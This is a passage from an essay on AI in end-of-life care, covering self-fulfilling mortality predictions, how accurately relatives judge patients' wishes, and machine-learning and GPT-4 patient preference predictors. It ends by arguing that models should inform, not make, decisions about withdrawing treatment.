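| Predicted to die, but recovered | 12 | 0 |
| Predicted to recover, but died | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted to recover, and recovered | 30 | 30 |
| Predictions of death that came true | 80% | 100% |
| All predictions that came true | 78% | 90% |

The model's mistakes have killed 12 people, and those deaths have raised its measured accuracy because they count as correct predictions. A model that chose 60 patients at random would also be right about all 60 if doctors withdrew life support from them. A new model trained on these records would learn that patients like the 12 always die.

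Doctors' own forecasts have the same problem. Jonathan Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied American patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within three days of a cardiac arrest because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Comparing these patients with similar ones whose treatment continued, the team estimated that early withdrawal might cause about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, and that nearly two-thirds of those people might have recovered reasonably well. The estimate depends on how similar the two groups were. A model trained on American records would learn from those withdrawals, and it could spread one hospital's pessimistic forecasts to many others.

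Researchers can reduce the problem by testing models in places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment after cardiac arrest, as in some Italian and South Korean studies. They can also hide a new model's forecasts from the treating doctors, so that the forecasts can't influence whether treatment continues. The doctors' own pessimism can still influence that decision, so the researchers should report separately on patients who died after withdrawal. If they count those deaths as correct predictions, a family can't use the accuracy figure to decide whether to stop treatment.

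### How well relatives know the patient's wishes

James could have refused any treatment if he had been able to speak. Since he couldn't, the court had to rely largely on his family's account of him. Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their chosen representatives or next of kin tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person making them or had discussed treatment with that person beforehand.

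*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 68%. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, make the narrower claim that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically right. Those are the cases in which doctors most need to know what the patient would want.

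Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in ways that were hard to predict. A daughter who correctly remembers what her father said five years ago may still be wrong about what he would want now.

### Predicting preferences by machine

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in two 2014 papers. Researchers would survey many people about what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, sex and religion. When someone lost the capacity to decide, a statistical model would estimate what people like that person tended to want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) lists three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for the estimate. It could help relatives and doctors discuss the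 choice, serve as a weak default that applied unless a relative objected, or serve as a strong default that applied unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

Earp and colleagues would instead train a language model further on material about the individual patient. They give the example of S, who is 26 and has been in a vegetative state for six months. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. Developers could use her emails, medical records, social media posts and any health questionnaires she had answered, giving more weight to the medical material. Even if most women her age would refuse tube feeding, the model might find signs that S would want it. It would also estimate how strongly she held that preference and how she would want her family to make the decision.

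Earp and colleagues haven't yet tested this system. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say they are still working on a prototype, but other researchers have tested simpler versions.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want CPR. They built one model from demographic data, one from information likely to be in medical records, and one that added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three models predicted the participants' choices about CPR better than their partners did.

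In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict which of two treatments each of 50 artificial patients would choose. They had generated the patients' answers from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team tested GPT-4 on the choices 605 artificial patients made between donor kidneys.

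| Who or what predicted | What they predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and chosen representatives | Treatment wishes in imagined situations | 68% |
| Swiss survey models | Whether someone would want CPR | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, given 28 earlier answers | Choice between two cancer treatments | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, given one to five earlier answers | Choice between two donor kidneys | 75.5% to 80.0% |

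These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the questions differed. The artificial patients may also be more consistent than real ones, and choosing a kidney is very different from choosing whether to die. GPT-4 also needed a fair amount of information about the cancer patients. Given only five earlier answers, it was right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

A model can also reach 70% accuracy without learning anything about individuals. If 700 of every 1,000 people want CPR, a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 70% of the time and wrong about all 300 people who would refuse. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for people who want a treatment and people who don't.

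Two higher figures should be read with caution. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, reported 86.7% agreement between participants and an AI agent for planning future care. But it is easier for an agent to make a suggestion that a person agrees with than to predict an answer it could not have influenced. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which simulations of 1,052 Americans, built from long interviews, scored about 85% on a general survey. That score is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, its score is 68/80, or 85%. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve, but a score calculated this way can't be compared with the relatives' 68%.

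### Who such a tool could help

A patient with no family or close friends has the most to gain from a model that predicts her wishes. If nobody in the hospital knows her, a prediction that is right 70% of the time may be better than a doctor's guess based on what the doctor would want. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a Singapore project intended partly for people growing old alone. But someone who lives alone may leave less material for the model to learn from.

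Relatives might benefit too. Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. According to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, many suffered emotional effects that lasted for months or years. A son who learns that his father probably would have refused the ventilator may be less likely to feel that he alone chose his father's death. But he may feel worse if the model predicts that his father would have wanted to continue treatment and he still thinks it should stop. Nobody has tested which happens more often.

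### A prediction is not a choice

Under English law, a patient's valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors if it applies to the situation, whereas a prediction that the patient would have refused is only evidence. Funer and Hempeler argue that this difference would remain even if the prediction were very accurate, because a person who writes down a refusal has thought about it and authorised others to act on it. They would rather use AI to help more people write such instructions. Earp and colleagues accept that instructions are better when they exist, but reply that decades of effort have persuaded few people to write them, and that the instructions people do write often don't fit what happens.

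The law on representatives supports Funer and Hempeler. Hale notes that someone who holds a patient's power of attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. If a patient has to deliberately give even her husband this power, a model she never appointed shouldn't have it just because it is accurate.

A patient may also care who decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients would prefer a relative or other representative to decide for them, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 90%. Some may trust a wife's judgment even if she might guess their choice wrong.

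Predictions based on groups may also miss what the individual patient wants. Asking what most men of James's age would want is very close to the "reasonable patient" test that the Supreme Court rejected. James had fought his cancer, and his family thought he would fight again. Patient records can also mislead a model. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model could mistake that mistrust for a wish to have every possible treatment. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time, so a model trained on the orders might learn what doctors wrote instead of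 what patients wanted.

Training a language model on one patient's own words may not fully solve this. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) added statements of patients' values to two medical cases and asked several general models how aggressive the treatment should be, on a five-point scale. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but changed their recommendations by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. In the heart case, GPT-5.2's recommendation scored 4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2. The result is tentative because it rests on only two cases, but a hospital's choice of supplier could affect the recommended treatment more than what the patient had said.

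*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's emails contain good evidence of her wishes, relatives can read it themselves. Earp and colleagues imagine a model citing a 1990 email in which a man called John said he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. The email would be more useful to John's family than a statement that he had an 83% chance of refusing treatment, because they could remember whether he had been upset that day or later changed his mind. But they might never have found it among 40,000 others, so a machine could help by searching for such messages and showing them in full.

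### Placing the three questions

| Question | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|
| What will happen if treatment continues? | Machine informs |
| What would this patient want? | Machine informs |
| Is continuing in the patient's interests? | Human alone |

Doctors should write down their own forecast before they see the model's, and they should know how well the model performed on patients whose treatment continued. A forecast of death shouldn't be the only reason to withdraw life support.

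For the second question, the machine should first search for what the patient said. A statistical prediction is a last resort, for when neither the patient's words nor the people who know her provide an answer. Even then it shouldn't be the default, because a doctor under pressure could accept it without question. If the patient has no family, English law normally provides an independent advocate, who should see the prediction and be able to challenge it.

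The third question, like Ruth's repayment, has no correct answer to check against. In James's case, the lawyers agreed on a list of considerations, including the pain of treatment, the pleasure he took in his family, and the wrong of letting him die amid bitterness and grievance, but they gave none of these a weight. A doctor, or a judge if there is a dispute, has to weigh them for this patient and explain the result to his family. Earp and colleagues also want humans to remain responsible for the decision.

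The decision as a whole belongs on the second step, where a machine informs the person who decides. The doctors may learn from a model that James will probably die and that he would probably have wanted to continue treatment, but the model shouldn't recommend whether to stop it.
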